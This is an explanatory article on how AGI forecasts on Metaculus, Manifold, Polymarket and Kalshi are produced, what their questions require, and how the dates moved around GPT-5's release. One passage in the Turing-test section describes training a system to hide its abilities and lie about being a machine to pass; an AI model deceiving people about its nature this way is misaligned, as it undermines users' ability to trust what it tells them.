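# How AGI forecasts on Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi moved around the launch of GPT-5

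## What happened in August 2025, and how do the four platforms turn opinions into numbers?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and opinions about when it will arrive differ widely. Several websites collect forecasts of the date and publish a number that anyone can follow from day to day. Four of them are Metaculus, where volunteers submit probabilities; Manifold, where people bet play money; and Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade for real money.

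On 7 August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5. Many observers took it as a sign that AI progress had slowed. It is hard to tell whether the AGI forecasts moved with that judgment, because the four platforms produce their numbers in different ways and reward forecasters for different things.

### The launch of GPT-5

GPT-5 arrived late. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* traces the delays that followed. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the project was straining OpenAI's computing capacity. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap. In April he postponed GPT-5 again and released o3 and o4-mini, two "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. By August, according to AP News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI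 hype is justified* (2025), people were watching the release to learn whether AI was advancing fast or had reached a plateau.

Altman did little to lower expectations. He called GPT-5 "a significant step along our path to AGI" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI unveils GPT-5, a new flagship AI model with high accuracy*, 2025) and compared it to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything" (Constellation Research, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*, 2025).

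According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), GPT-5 combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. In ChatGPT, it replaced GPT-4o, o3 and three other models at once. OpenAI reported scores of 94.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. It also reported that the model matched or outperformed experts in about half the cases on an internal test of professional work in more than 40 occupations.

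The rollout went badly. On 8 August Altman said that the router had broken the day before, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users had also lost the older models without notice. Willison reported that Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying users, and that it was back in their menus by 12 August. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, described a weekend of customer anger after an announcement that OpenAI had meant as a triumph. A week later Altman conceded in an interview that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout". He also said that developers' traffic to OpenAI's models had doubled in 48 hours, but Futurism, which relayed the interview, noted that his word was the only evidence for this.

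Much of this anger had little to do with how capable the model was. For example, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer missed the "warmth" of GPT-4o. Someone could share that complaint without having a view on AGI.

The complaint about GPT-5 that bears on AGI is that it was not much better than earlier models, and whether that is true depends on which earlier models it is compared with. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 were dramatic, as were those from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 solved 65%. (OpenAI's higher figure comes from its own test set-up, on a subset of 477 tasks.) But users had spent the spring and summer of 2025 with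 o3 and its rivals, and GPT-5 was only a small improvement on those. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* ranks the model first of the 136 it tracked at the time of release, with 150 points on its capability index against 147 for the best models that OpenAI and xAI had released in June and July. xAI's July model beat GPT-5 by 16% to 10% on the reasoning puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

### What METR measured

The measure that people cited most against the talk of a slowdown came from METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's "50% time horizon" at about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR arrives at such a figure in four steps:

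1. It pays skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them.
2. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent, several times each.
3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time for the task.
4. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The result measures how difficult the tasks are. It does not mean that GPT-5 works alone for two hours or does half of everything a person can do in that time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are also cleaner than real work, and a computer can score them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that when METR ran an agent on a few real programming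 jobs, the agent's code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review.

METR's estimates rose from about 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 in April to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 less than four months later. That is a doubling roughly every six and a half months, which matches the long-run pace since 2019 of one every seven. But the pace had quickened to a doubling every few months in 2024 and 2025, as Obsolete notes, and GPT-5 is somewhat below that faster trend. No single release can settle which trend is right. In November, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and called the result on-trend. The safest reading is that GPT-5 gave no evidence of a stall or of a further acceleration.

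### Metaculus: a weighted pool of unpaid forecasts

On Metaculus, anyone can register, read a question with its resolution criteria (the written rules for settling it), and enter a probability. For a question about a date, the forecaster draws a curve that spreads probability over the years. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that forecasters buy no shares and stake no money, so the site is not a prediction market, though people often call it one.

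Metaculus then combines the entries into a "community prediction". It keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√n, so recent forecasts count for far more. With 100 forecasters, the ten newest forecasts carry about 43% of the weight. With 1,600, the newest 40, or 2.5% of the total, carry about 40%. A small group that reacts to the news can therefore move the community prediction a good deal even if nobody else updates.

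Metaculus's community prediction can move even when nobody changes their mind. In an example from Metaculus that uses an unweighted median for simplicity, Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%. Forecasts can also be withdrawn automatically. Under the rules in October 2025, a forecast lapsed by default after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renewed it. For a question that runs for decades, that takes years.

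On a date question, the combined curve shows the probability that the event will have happened by each date. The median date is where the curve reaches 50%. The interquartile range runs from the date at 25% to the date at 75% and indicates how unsure the crowd is. If the curve passes 25% in 2028, 50% in 2033 and 75% in 2045, the median date is 2033 and the interquartile range is 2028 to 2045.

Forecasters work for scores, places on leaderboards, medals, cash prizes in some tournaments, and the pleasure of being right. Metaculus uses "proper" scoring rules, under which an honest report earns the best expected score. Its *Scores FAQ* also discusses a naive first attempt at a rule, which awards points equal to the probability that a forecaster gave to the true outcome. Under that rule, someone who believed in an 80% chance would expect 0.68 points for reporting 80% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and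 0.8 points for reporting 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

That incentive is weaker for AGI questions because forecasters are scored only when a question resolves. The site's good calibration record (events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) comes from questions that have already resolved, so it doesn't cover questions about AGI in the 2030s.

### Manifold: play money and an automatic counterparty

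Manifold is a true market, but its currency, mana, has no cash value, and new users receive 1,000 mana free. The company also used to run "sweepstakes" markets with cash prizes, but in a March 2025 letter to investors it said it had closed them and returned to play money. All the Manifold prices around the GPT-5 launch are therefore play-money prices. In the same letter, Manifold claimed that a significant fraction of its active users came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and large trading firms. It gave no count and was pitching to investors, but if the claim is roughly right, some of the people betting on AGI there were building the systems they were betting on.

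Any user can open a market, and its creator usually decides how it resolves. Each share in the correct outcome pays one mana, so a price of 0.75 mana implies a probability of 75%. Traders can post offers to each other at a chosen price. When no such offer is available, they trade with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* sets out the rule for yes-or-no markets. The program holds a pool of YES shares and a pool of NO shares, and after each trade it must keep a weighted geometric mean of the two pools constant. For a market that opens at 50% the weights are equal, so the product of the pools stays fixed, and the probability is

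NO shares ÷ (YES shares + NO shares).

A pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares gives a probability of 50%. Suppose a trader bets 50 mana on YES. The program turns the money into 50 shares of each kind and adds them to the pool, which makes 150 and 150. It then gives the trader YES shares until the number of YES shares times the number of NO shares is back at 10,000. This leaves 66.7 YES shares in the pool and gives the trader 83.3. The new probability is 150 ÷ 216.7, or 69%, a rise of 19 points. If the pool had held 1,000 of each, the same bet would have moved the probability to 52%. The size of the pool is the market's liquidity, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price much.

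Traders on Manifold gain mana by buying shares low and selling them high, or by holding the right shares until the market resolves. They can use mana to place more bets and gain status among other users. Manifold argues that this prestige is enough motivation, and cites its public calibration record.

### Polymarket and Kalshi: buyers matched with sellers

Polymarket and Kalshi each keep an order book, a list of standing offers, and pair a person who wants Yes with one who wants No, instead of using a program that must always trade. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* gives an example in which one trader pays 70 cents for Yes and another pays 30 cents for No. Whoever is right collects the combined $1. The Yes price of 70 cents implies a 70% probability, because at that price a buyer breaks even on average only if the event happens 70% of the time.

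The highest bid is usually below the lowest offer to sell. Polymarket gives the example of a market where the highest bid for YES is 34 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 40. The 6-cent gap is the bid-ask spread, and the site displays the midpoint, 37%, even if nobody has traded at that price. Someone who thinks the chance is 38% has no reason to trade, since buying costs 40 cents and selling brings in 34, so the price doesn't reflect that opinion. When the spread exceeds 10 cents, Polymarket instead shows the last traded price, which may be old.

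Polymarket and Kalshi differ mainly in the currency they use and their legal status. Dubach's *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* describes Polymarket as an order book on the Polygon blockchain that settles in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Kalshi uses ordinary dollars. Sports Illustrated's *How to Use the Kalshi App* explains that Kalshi is a Designated Contract Market, the American legal category for a licensed derivatives exchange, and is regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. People trade for profit on both exchanges, and Polymarket also pays people to keep open offers in its order book.

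Profit is a stronger motive than a medal, but it distorts the prices of unlikely and distant events. Suppose "AGI before 2027" trades at 5 cents in August 2025. A trader who is certain it won't happen can buy No at 95 cents and collect $1 about seventeen months later, a return of roughly 3.7% a year. If a savings account pays 4% and the exchange pays no interest on the stake, the trade isn't worth making. The price can therefore stay at 5 cents even if nobody thinks the chance is that high, so low prices on AGI contracts are better read as upper limits on the probability traders assign.

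### From a series of contracts to a median date

A single contract gives the probability of AGI before one deadline. To get a date that can stand beside a Metaculus median, one needs several deadlines. Suppose, with invented prices, that a platform lists these three:

| Contract | Price | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2027 | 15¢ | 15% |
| AGI before 2028 | 30¢ | 30% |
| AGI before 2030 | 55¢ | 55% |

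At these prices, the probability passes 50% between the start of 2028 and the start of 2030, so the median date falls within those two years. A more precise estimate requires an assumption, usually that probability rises evenly between deadlines. On that assumption, the probability reaches 50% after rising 20 of the 25 points between the second and third contracts, which takes four fifths of the two years and puts the median at about August 2029.

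This figure is sensitive to small price changes. If the last contract falls from 55 to 51 cents, a change smaller than many bid-ask spreads, the median moves to late November 2029. If it falls to 49 cents, we can say only that the median is in 2030 or later. The contracts can't give a 75% date at any of these prices because none extends that far, whereas Metaculus forecasters can assign probability to much later years. The method also works only if all the contracts in the series pay out on the same event, which for AGI depends on how each question defines it.

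## What would have to happen for each AGI question to resolve?

The AGI questions on the four platforms depend on different events. Metaculus's best-known AGI question requires a machine that can build a model car. Some of Manifold's main markets require a chatbot to fool human judges. Most AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket pay if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. Two people who agree about the future of AI can therefore give dates years apart if they are answering different questions.

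### The strong AGI question

Metaculus question 5121, the strong AGI question, concerns the date when someone devises, tests and publicly announces the first "general AI system". Manifold hosts a copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which resolves by the same rules. A single system must pass four tests:

1. It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Human judges exchange text, images and audio with hidden partners and use difficult questions to find out which one is the machine.
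2. Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
3. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, it answers at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject and averages at least 90%.
4. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, it solves at least 90% of the interview-level ones with its first answer.

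The system must also be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. It should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on a knowledge question or report its progress while it builds the car. People could argue about whether GPT-5 is a single system, because it has two kinds of model behind a router.

The question resolves as soon as one of three things happens: someone demonstrates a system that passes every test, its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it would pass, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decides by majority vote. Metaculus's administrators judge whether a Turing test was well designed.

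A false yes could most easily come from the developers' statement, since a company could sincerely overrate its own system and never put it through the tests. The tests themselves also allow some leeway, because a "sufficiently similar" Turing test or assembly task counts. The car assembly task could cause a false no, because a system that did every kind of office work as well as people do would leave the question open if it could not control a robot's hands.

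In *Forecasting AGI* (February 2025), the forecasting blogger Alvin Ånestrand compared the AGI questions on all four platforms. He judged that robotics and APPS were the requirements furthest from being met, and that robotics would probably come last. The best MMLU score he cited was GPT-4o's 88.7%, just short of the required average. The only APPS score he had was GPT-4's 22%, but he guessed from o3's results on a different coding test that o3 would score above 50%. AI coding has improved a lot since then, so robotics is now even more likely to be the last requirement met.

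GPT-5 was a language model, so its launch in August 2025 gave forecasters little evidence about robots. If they expected robotics to be the last requirement to be met, even a deeply disappointing GPT-5 gave them little reason to move the strong AGI date.

### Benchmarks that nobody runs

Ånestrand had to guess at o3's APPS score because, as he noted, most of the best models had not been tested on either MMLU or APPS. AI companies have little reason to run an old benchmark once the leading models all score near the top, since developers learn almost nothing from another result and it won't impress customers. A system could therefore be capable of the required score for years before anyone tested it.

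Old benchmarks also contain mistakes. If 5% of APPS problems had faulty checks that reject correct programs, a system would have to solve 94.7% of the sound problems to reach 90% overall. If 10% did, it would have to solve every sound problem. Ånestrand ranked robotics over coding provided that APPS doesn't have too many errors.

The rules of the strong AGI question ease the problem by letting a developer's statement or a committee vote replace a missing score. The question resolves to the date when a talk, press release or paper first described the system and its capabilities to the public, even if the judges decide later. If a company releases a capable system in 2027 and a volunteer first runs APPS on it in 2029, the committee could choose 2027, when the company described the system, or 2029, when someone first reported that particular ability. The wording supports either date, so forecasters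 have to predict how the judges will read it as well as how AI will develop.

### Is the strong AGI question too easy or too hard?

People have criticised the question from both sides. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves YES if the market's creator would find it absurd to call the system that settles the Metaculus question AGI. The creator worries that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, could still pass the four tests. As a rough guide, real AGI should face no fundamental barrier to running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war. An undated snapshot shows traders leaning towards "too weak", at 76%, but the sums involved are below 200 mana, less than a fifth of what every new user gets free, so this is the opinion of a few people.

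Ånestrand thought the question's criteria were too strict, because an AI could transform the world without robotic skills, but also too lenient, because a system could pass exams and coding tests without being able to work independently enough to replace remote workers.

These complaints are compatible. The four tests cover knowledge, short programming problems, conversation and manual assembly, but they don't measure whether a system can carry out a project over several weeks, which is closer to what METR's time horizons track. Depending on which abilities arrive first, the question could resolve well before or well after most people would say AGI exists. The worry about robots seems more serious for the 2025 forecasts, because the assembly test adds years to the date for a reason unrelated to intellectual work.

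### The weak AGI question

The weak AGI question, Metaculus question 3479, involves no robot. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four easier tests, again for one unified system:

1. It passes a Turing test of the type that would have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
2. It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about pronouns. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase.
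3. It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must work from images of the pages and have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Language models have long been good enough at pronouns and school mathematics, but the SAT requirement's limit on training data is harder to meet. A model trained on a large part of the web has almost certainly read more than ten SAT exams, so a literal reading would disqualify nearly every modern chatbot. If a dispute arises, the question's author and two experts he picks would have to decide whether to enforce the limit.

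The Turing test or the video game will probably be the last of the four weak AGI criteria to be met, because someone has to arrange them. The forecast date therefore depends partly on whether anyone does. The Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest, has not run since 2019. Specialised game-playing programs beat Montezuma's Revenge years ago, but they could not pass the other three tests. Chatbot companies gain little from training a model to play a 1984 game.

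### Turing tests and personal judgment on Manifold

Some of Manifold's main AGI markets also resolve based on a Turing test. In one, traders bet on the year an AI will pass a "high-quality" Turing test, a phrase that does not by itself specify the test's length, the number of judges or the pass mark.

*Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* uses the test from a $20,000 wager on Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers run by the Long Now Foundation. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, bet that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet that none will. Under the procedure quoted in the question, three judges each interview the computer and three human "foils" by text message. A committee appoints the foils, whom the judges do not know. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince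 at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three foils.

*A wager on the Turing test* (2002) leaves the detailed rules to the same committee. The committee therefore has to exist, agree on a procedure and find an entrant before the deadline. If the committee is slow, the answer could be no even though a capable machine exists.

Finding an entrant may be the hardest part. Ordinary chatbots readily say that they are AI, and they know too much to pass as human. A judge could ask for a poem in six languages within a minute, and an excellent answer would show that it came from a machine. To win, a developer would have to train a system to hide its abilities and lie about what it is for two hours at a time, which has little commercial use.

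A question could also wrongly resolve yes. In 2014 the organisers of a London event declared that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found it lacking, did not claim his winnings, and expected a long period of dubious claims. A careless judge could resolve a loosely worded market to yes because of one such claim.

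Small differences between Turing tests may matter a good deal. In September 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), which uses the Kurzweil–Kapor test, had a community prediction of 85%. That month, forecasters on the site's question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test gave a 50% chance of success by April 2029 and 75% by December 2033. This implies a chance between 50% and 75% before 2030, at least ten points lower than on the first question. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because the groups of forecasters also differed, with 524 people on the first question and 174 on the second.

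Other Manifold markets don't use the Turing test. Ånestrand's comparison used a series by a user called RemNi, with one market for each year. The series defines AGI as an AI that could in theory perform any intellectual task that a human can, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience. Ånestrand preferred this definition to Metaculus's because it is close to the ordinary meaning of AGI. But the outcome is subjective, since it depends on what one person thinks the words mean.

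*By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, from October 2025, replaces that personal judgment with a score. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed grading AI on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing. They gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 58%. The market requires a score above 95%, either from the same researchers or from a third party using comparable methods. The AI must be available to outside customers, and someone must publish the score within six months of its release. The market's creator told a trader that "by" means "before", so a system released in July 2027 would not count for the 2027 option.

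### Contracts on an announcement

Kalshi lists a contract on an AI passing a Turing test, but the AGI contracts that drew attention on Kalshi and Polymarket resolve based on an announcement. Kalshi's resolves to Yes, without any test, if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, with the outcome "verified from OpenAI". Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of the contract in a cryptocurrency app, reproduces this rule.

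Polymarket's version also pays if "an official representative" of OpenAI makes the announcement. Its main source is OpenAI, but a consensus of credible news reports can also count. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* classes the contract as having multiple sources and no tie-break, meaning the rules don't settle a conflict between OpenAI and the press. Disputes go to UMA, an "optimistic oracle". Someone puts up a deposit and proposes an outcome, which stands unless someone else challenges it. If the challenge goes ahead, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on the outcome.

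An exaggeration by OpenAI would be enough to resolve the contracts yes without real AGI. They could also resolve no even though AGI existed, if Google or Anthropic built it first or if OpenAI built it and called it something else. Ånestrand would not have been surprised if OpenAI had announced AGI as marketing, so he expected the contracts to overstate the chance of real AGI.

The prices he recorded in February 2025 fit that view. Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025 at 27%, and Kalshi put it at 24%. RemNi's Manifold market put the chance that any developer would achieve AGI that year at 14%. Traders therefore rated an announcement by one company as nearly twice as likely as AGI itself. Some of that gap may arise because real-money markets tend to overprice unlikely events.

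### What OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI

Whether OpenAI would make such a claim depended partly on its agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, under a clause that Willison (2026) traces from 2019 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars, so a 2023 agreement added a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

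When GPT-5 came out, a press release declaring AGI would have been enough for Yes contracts to pay out, but it would not on its own have released OpenAI from its obligations.

The two companies revised the terms on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a further revision that removed most of what depended on AGI:

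| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | End when the panel verifies AGI | Run through 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | None: the licence is non-exclusive, and OpenAI may sell through any cloud provider |
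| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

Under the October terms, AGI was worth a great deal to OpenAI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20%, so ending it early would have let OpenAI keep another $2 billion of every $10 billion in covered revenue. OpenAI could also have sold its models through Microsoft's competitors.

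But OpenAI would receive the reward only if the panel agreed. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had disagreed, the forecasting contracts would still have paid out, because they depended on the announcement. OpenAI would have gained nothing, embarrassed itself and antagonized a shareholder that owned about 27% of the company. It therefore had a reason to wait until it had a strong case.

The April 2026 terms removed the reward for declaring AGI, and Willison concluded that the clause no longer had any effect. The terms also removed much of the risk, because OpenAI's executives could now talk loosely about AGI without starting a contractual dispute. Such talk could still be useful publicity.

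### What counts as an announcement?

Four months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tested this wording when he told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman did not answer yes or no, according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

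Journalists and commentators interpreted Greg Brockman's remarks differently. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took Brockman at his word and quoted him as saying "I think we're there". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, wrote that OpenAI had not officially declared AGI and that Brockman had only come close to declaring the start of an era. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* pointed to the phrase's commercial context, as OpenAI was planning to list its shares.

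Remarks like these could more easily satisfy Polymarket's wording than Kalshi's. A company president is clearly an official representative, and news reports can serve as evidence, so the remaining dispute is whether "I think we're there" counts as an announcement. Kalshi's rule requires OpenAI itself to announce AGI, and one executive's stated belief is weaker evidence that it has. Under either rule, a trader could have predicted Astra's abilities perfectly and still not known which side would be paid.

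### One forecaster, five answers

A hypothetical forecaster, Dana, can show how far wording alone can separate forecasts. At the start of 2026, she thinks there is no chance of AGI, in the ordinary sense, arriving that year. Her probability that it has arrived then rises by 10 points a year, from zero at the start of 2027 to 100% at the start of 2037, so her median date is the start of 2032.

She needs a few more assumptions to answer the platforms' questions. All the numbers are invented:

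| Question | Dana's extra assumption | Median date | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in the ordinary sense | None | Start of 2032 | 30% |
| Weak AGI question | A system could pass two years before AGI, but it takes a year for anyone to run the tests | Start of 2031 | 40% |
| Strong AGI question | Robots can build the car two years after AGI | Start of 2034 | 10% |
| Long Bets Turing test | A system could pass a year before AGI, with a 60% chance that the committee tests it in time | No date: single deadline | 24% |
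| OpenAI announces AGI | 10% chance in each year without an earlier announcement, whatever its systems can do | July 2032 | 34% |

Dana's view of AI progress is the same in every row, but her probability for the period before 2030 ranges from 10% to 40%, and her median dates differ by up to three years.

The last row is the least stable. Suppose Dana reads the April 2026 agreement, decides that OpenAI now has less reason to declare AGI, and cuts her yearly chance from 10% to 5%. Counted from the same starting date, her probability of an announcement before 2030 falls from 34% to 19%, and her median date moves from July 2032 to July 2039. That seven-year shift would look like a collapse of confidence in AI, even though its only cause was a change in a business contract.

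Real forecasts differ by even more than Dana's. On 30 October 2025, Metaculus's community prediction had a median date of 17 October 2027 for the weak AGI question and June 2033 for the strong one, a gap of more than five and a half years. Some of that gap may exist because different people answered the two questions, but the strong question's robotics requirement and tests that nobody has run could account for much of it. Ånestrand found a similar split between platforms in February 2025. RemNi's Manifold markets gave AGI a 47% chance of arriving before 2028, while the median date for Metaculus's strong AGI question was around the middle of 2030. He suggested that the platforms' different criteria could explain the split.

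Differences in resolution criteria are easy to miss when forecasts appear together. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timelines Dashboard* describes a site that displays forecasts for weak AGI, general AI and the Turing test from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi side by side. In late 2025, The Information reported an 11% to 15% chance on Kalshi and Polymarket that OpenAI would announce AGI the following year, alongside an even chance on Manifold that AGI would arrive before 2036. These forecasts are compatible because they concern different events and deadlines.

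## How far did the AGI dates on Metaculus and Manifold move?

Between February and November 2025, the median date for Metaculus's strong AGI question moved from April 2030 to August 2033. About two thirds of that move had happened by 9 August, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. The weak AGI date hardly changed in the first weeks after the launch, then slipped by six months during September and October. Manifold's AGI prices show no clear trend around the launch because they swing widely and few of them have a firm date.

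Both sites prominently display only the latest forecast, so most of the values below come from copies of the pages saved on known dates. These copies don't show how a forecast moved between those dates.

### The strong AGI date

The earliest dated values for the strong AGI question come from a December 2024 copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A dash marks a missing value.

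| Date of reading | 25% date | Median date | 75% date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | 26 July 2027 | 1 January 2032 | 9 April 2043 | 1,437 |
| Early February 2025 | 28 December 2026 | Mid-2030 | 27 March 2039 | — |
| 22 February 2025 | 10 October 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 18 April 2038 | 1,499 |
| 9 August 2025 | 28 November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 | 1,741 |
| 25 October 2025 | — | May 2033 | — | — |
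| 30 October 2025 | 13 October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | About 1,800 |
| 22 November 2025 | — | August 2033 | — | About 1,800 |
| January 2026 | — | November 2033 | — | — |

Between late December and 22 February, the median on Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* moved 21 months earlier, from the beginning of 2032 to 4 April 2030, the earliest date in the table. It was around the middle of 2030 when Ånestrand compared the platforms in *Forecasting AGI*. In early 2025, a commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the year in which an AI can pass a high-quality Turing test, noticed the change and wrote that the two sites used to be far apart but now both gave 2030.

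In the next reading, on 9 August, *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a median of July 2032. This was 27 months later than in February, accounting for most of the 38-month rise between February and 30 October. It was only six months later than in December 2024, so the forecast had roughly returned to its level before the winter's fall by the time GPT-5 came out. There are no readings from the 24 weeks between February and August, so the median may have climbed steadily or stayed near 2030 until July and then jumped.

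Forecasts made in the two days after the launch could in principle have produced the whole 27-month rise, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts so much weight. With 1,741 forecasters, the ten newest forecasts carry about 12% of the weight. Suppose that ten people forecast between 7 and 9 August and all of them ruled out AGI before July 2032. If Metaculus averages everyone's curves with these weights, and probability rises evenly between the quartiles, the median without those ten would have been around the middle of 2031. They would account for about 13 of the 27 months, and it would take about 23 such people to account for the whole rise.

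The question gained 242 forecasters between 22 February and 9 August, or about three every two days. People who revise an old forecast also count as recent, and a famous launch probably attracts more new forecasters and more revisions. Even so, two dozen people who all gave AGI no chance before mid-2032 would be a lot for one weekend, so most of the 27-month rise probably came before GPT-5.

The median did not rise faster after the launch either. It rose by an average of 4.9 months per calendar month between 22 February and 9 August, 4.1 between then and 30 October, and 1.7 from then until late January 2026. But there are no readings between 9 August and 25 October, so the median could have jumped sharply in mid-August and then changed little during the autumn.

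The quartiles moved differently from the median:

| | 22 February to 9 August | 9 August to 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| 25% date | 13½ months later | 10½ months later |
| Median date | 27 months later | 11 months later |
| 75% date | 44 months later | 42 months later |

The 75% date moved almost as far in the 12 weeks after 9 August as in the 24 weeks before it. The combined curve is so flat in the 2030s and 2040s that a small loss of probability pushes the 75% date back by years, so this row alone doesn't show that half of the change in the forecasts came after the launch.

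A fairer comparison uses the probabilities for a fixed date, again assuming that probability rises evenly between the quartiles. From February to August, the chance of AGI by April 2030 fell from 50% to about 38%, and the chance by April 2038 fell from 75% to about 65%. From August to the end of October, the chance by July 2032 fell from 50% to about 45%, and the chance by December 2041 fell from 75% to about 68%. By this measure too, the forecast moved more before August than after it, though the later change was not trivial.

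The interquartile range widened from 11.5 years in February to almost 17 in October. Most of this widening also reversed an earlier narrowing, since the range had been nearly 16 years in December 2024. The February forecast had an unusually early date and an unusually narrow range.

The 27-month shift may come partly from early forecasters moving their dates later and partly from newcomers who had always expected AGI later, so it does not show that the February forecasters changed their minds. By 9 August, the arrival of newcomers was enough by itself to cut the combined weight of forecasts not updated since 22 February to less than 5%. The August community prediction therefore came almost entirely from people who had joined or revised their forecasts after that date.

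### Rob Wiblin's two dates

In a widely repeated summary of the year, Wiblin (2026) said that Metaculus's strong AGI forecast went from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033. He was speaking on *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded on 29 January 2026. The November 2033 date fits the saved copies, which show the median at August 2033 in late November 2025 and rising. The July 2031 date seems to conflict with them, since the median they show for February is 15 months earlier than that.

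The two figures probably differ because the median was falling quickly when the year began. If it fell evenly between 22 December, when it stood at 1 January 2032, and early February, when it stood at the middle of 2030, it passed July 2031 in the first week of January. Wiblin's figure would then be right for the start of the year, and the April 2030 figure would be right for 22 February. Without a copy from January, this remains an inference.

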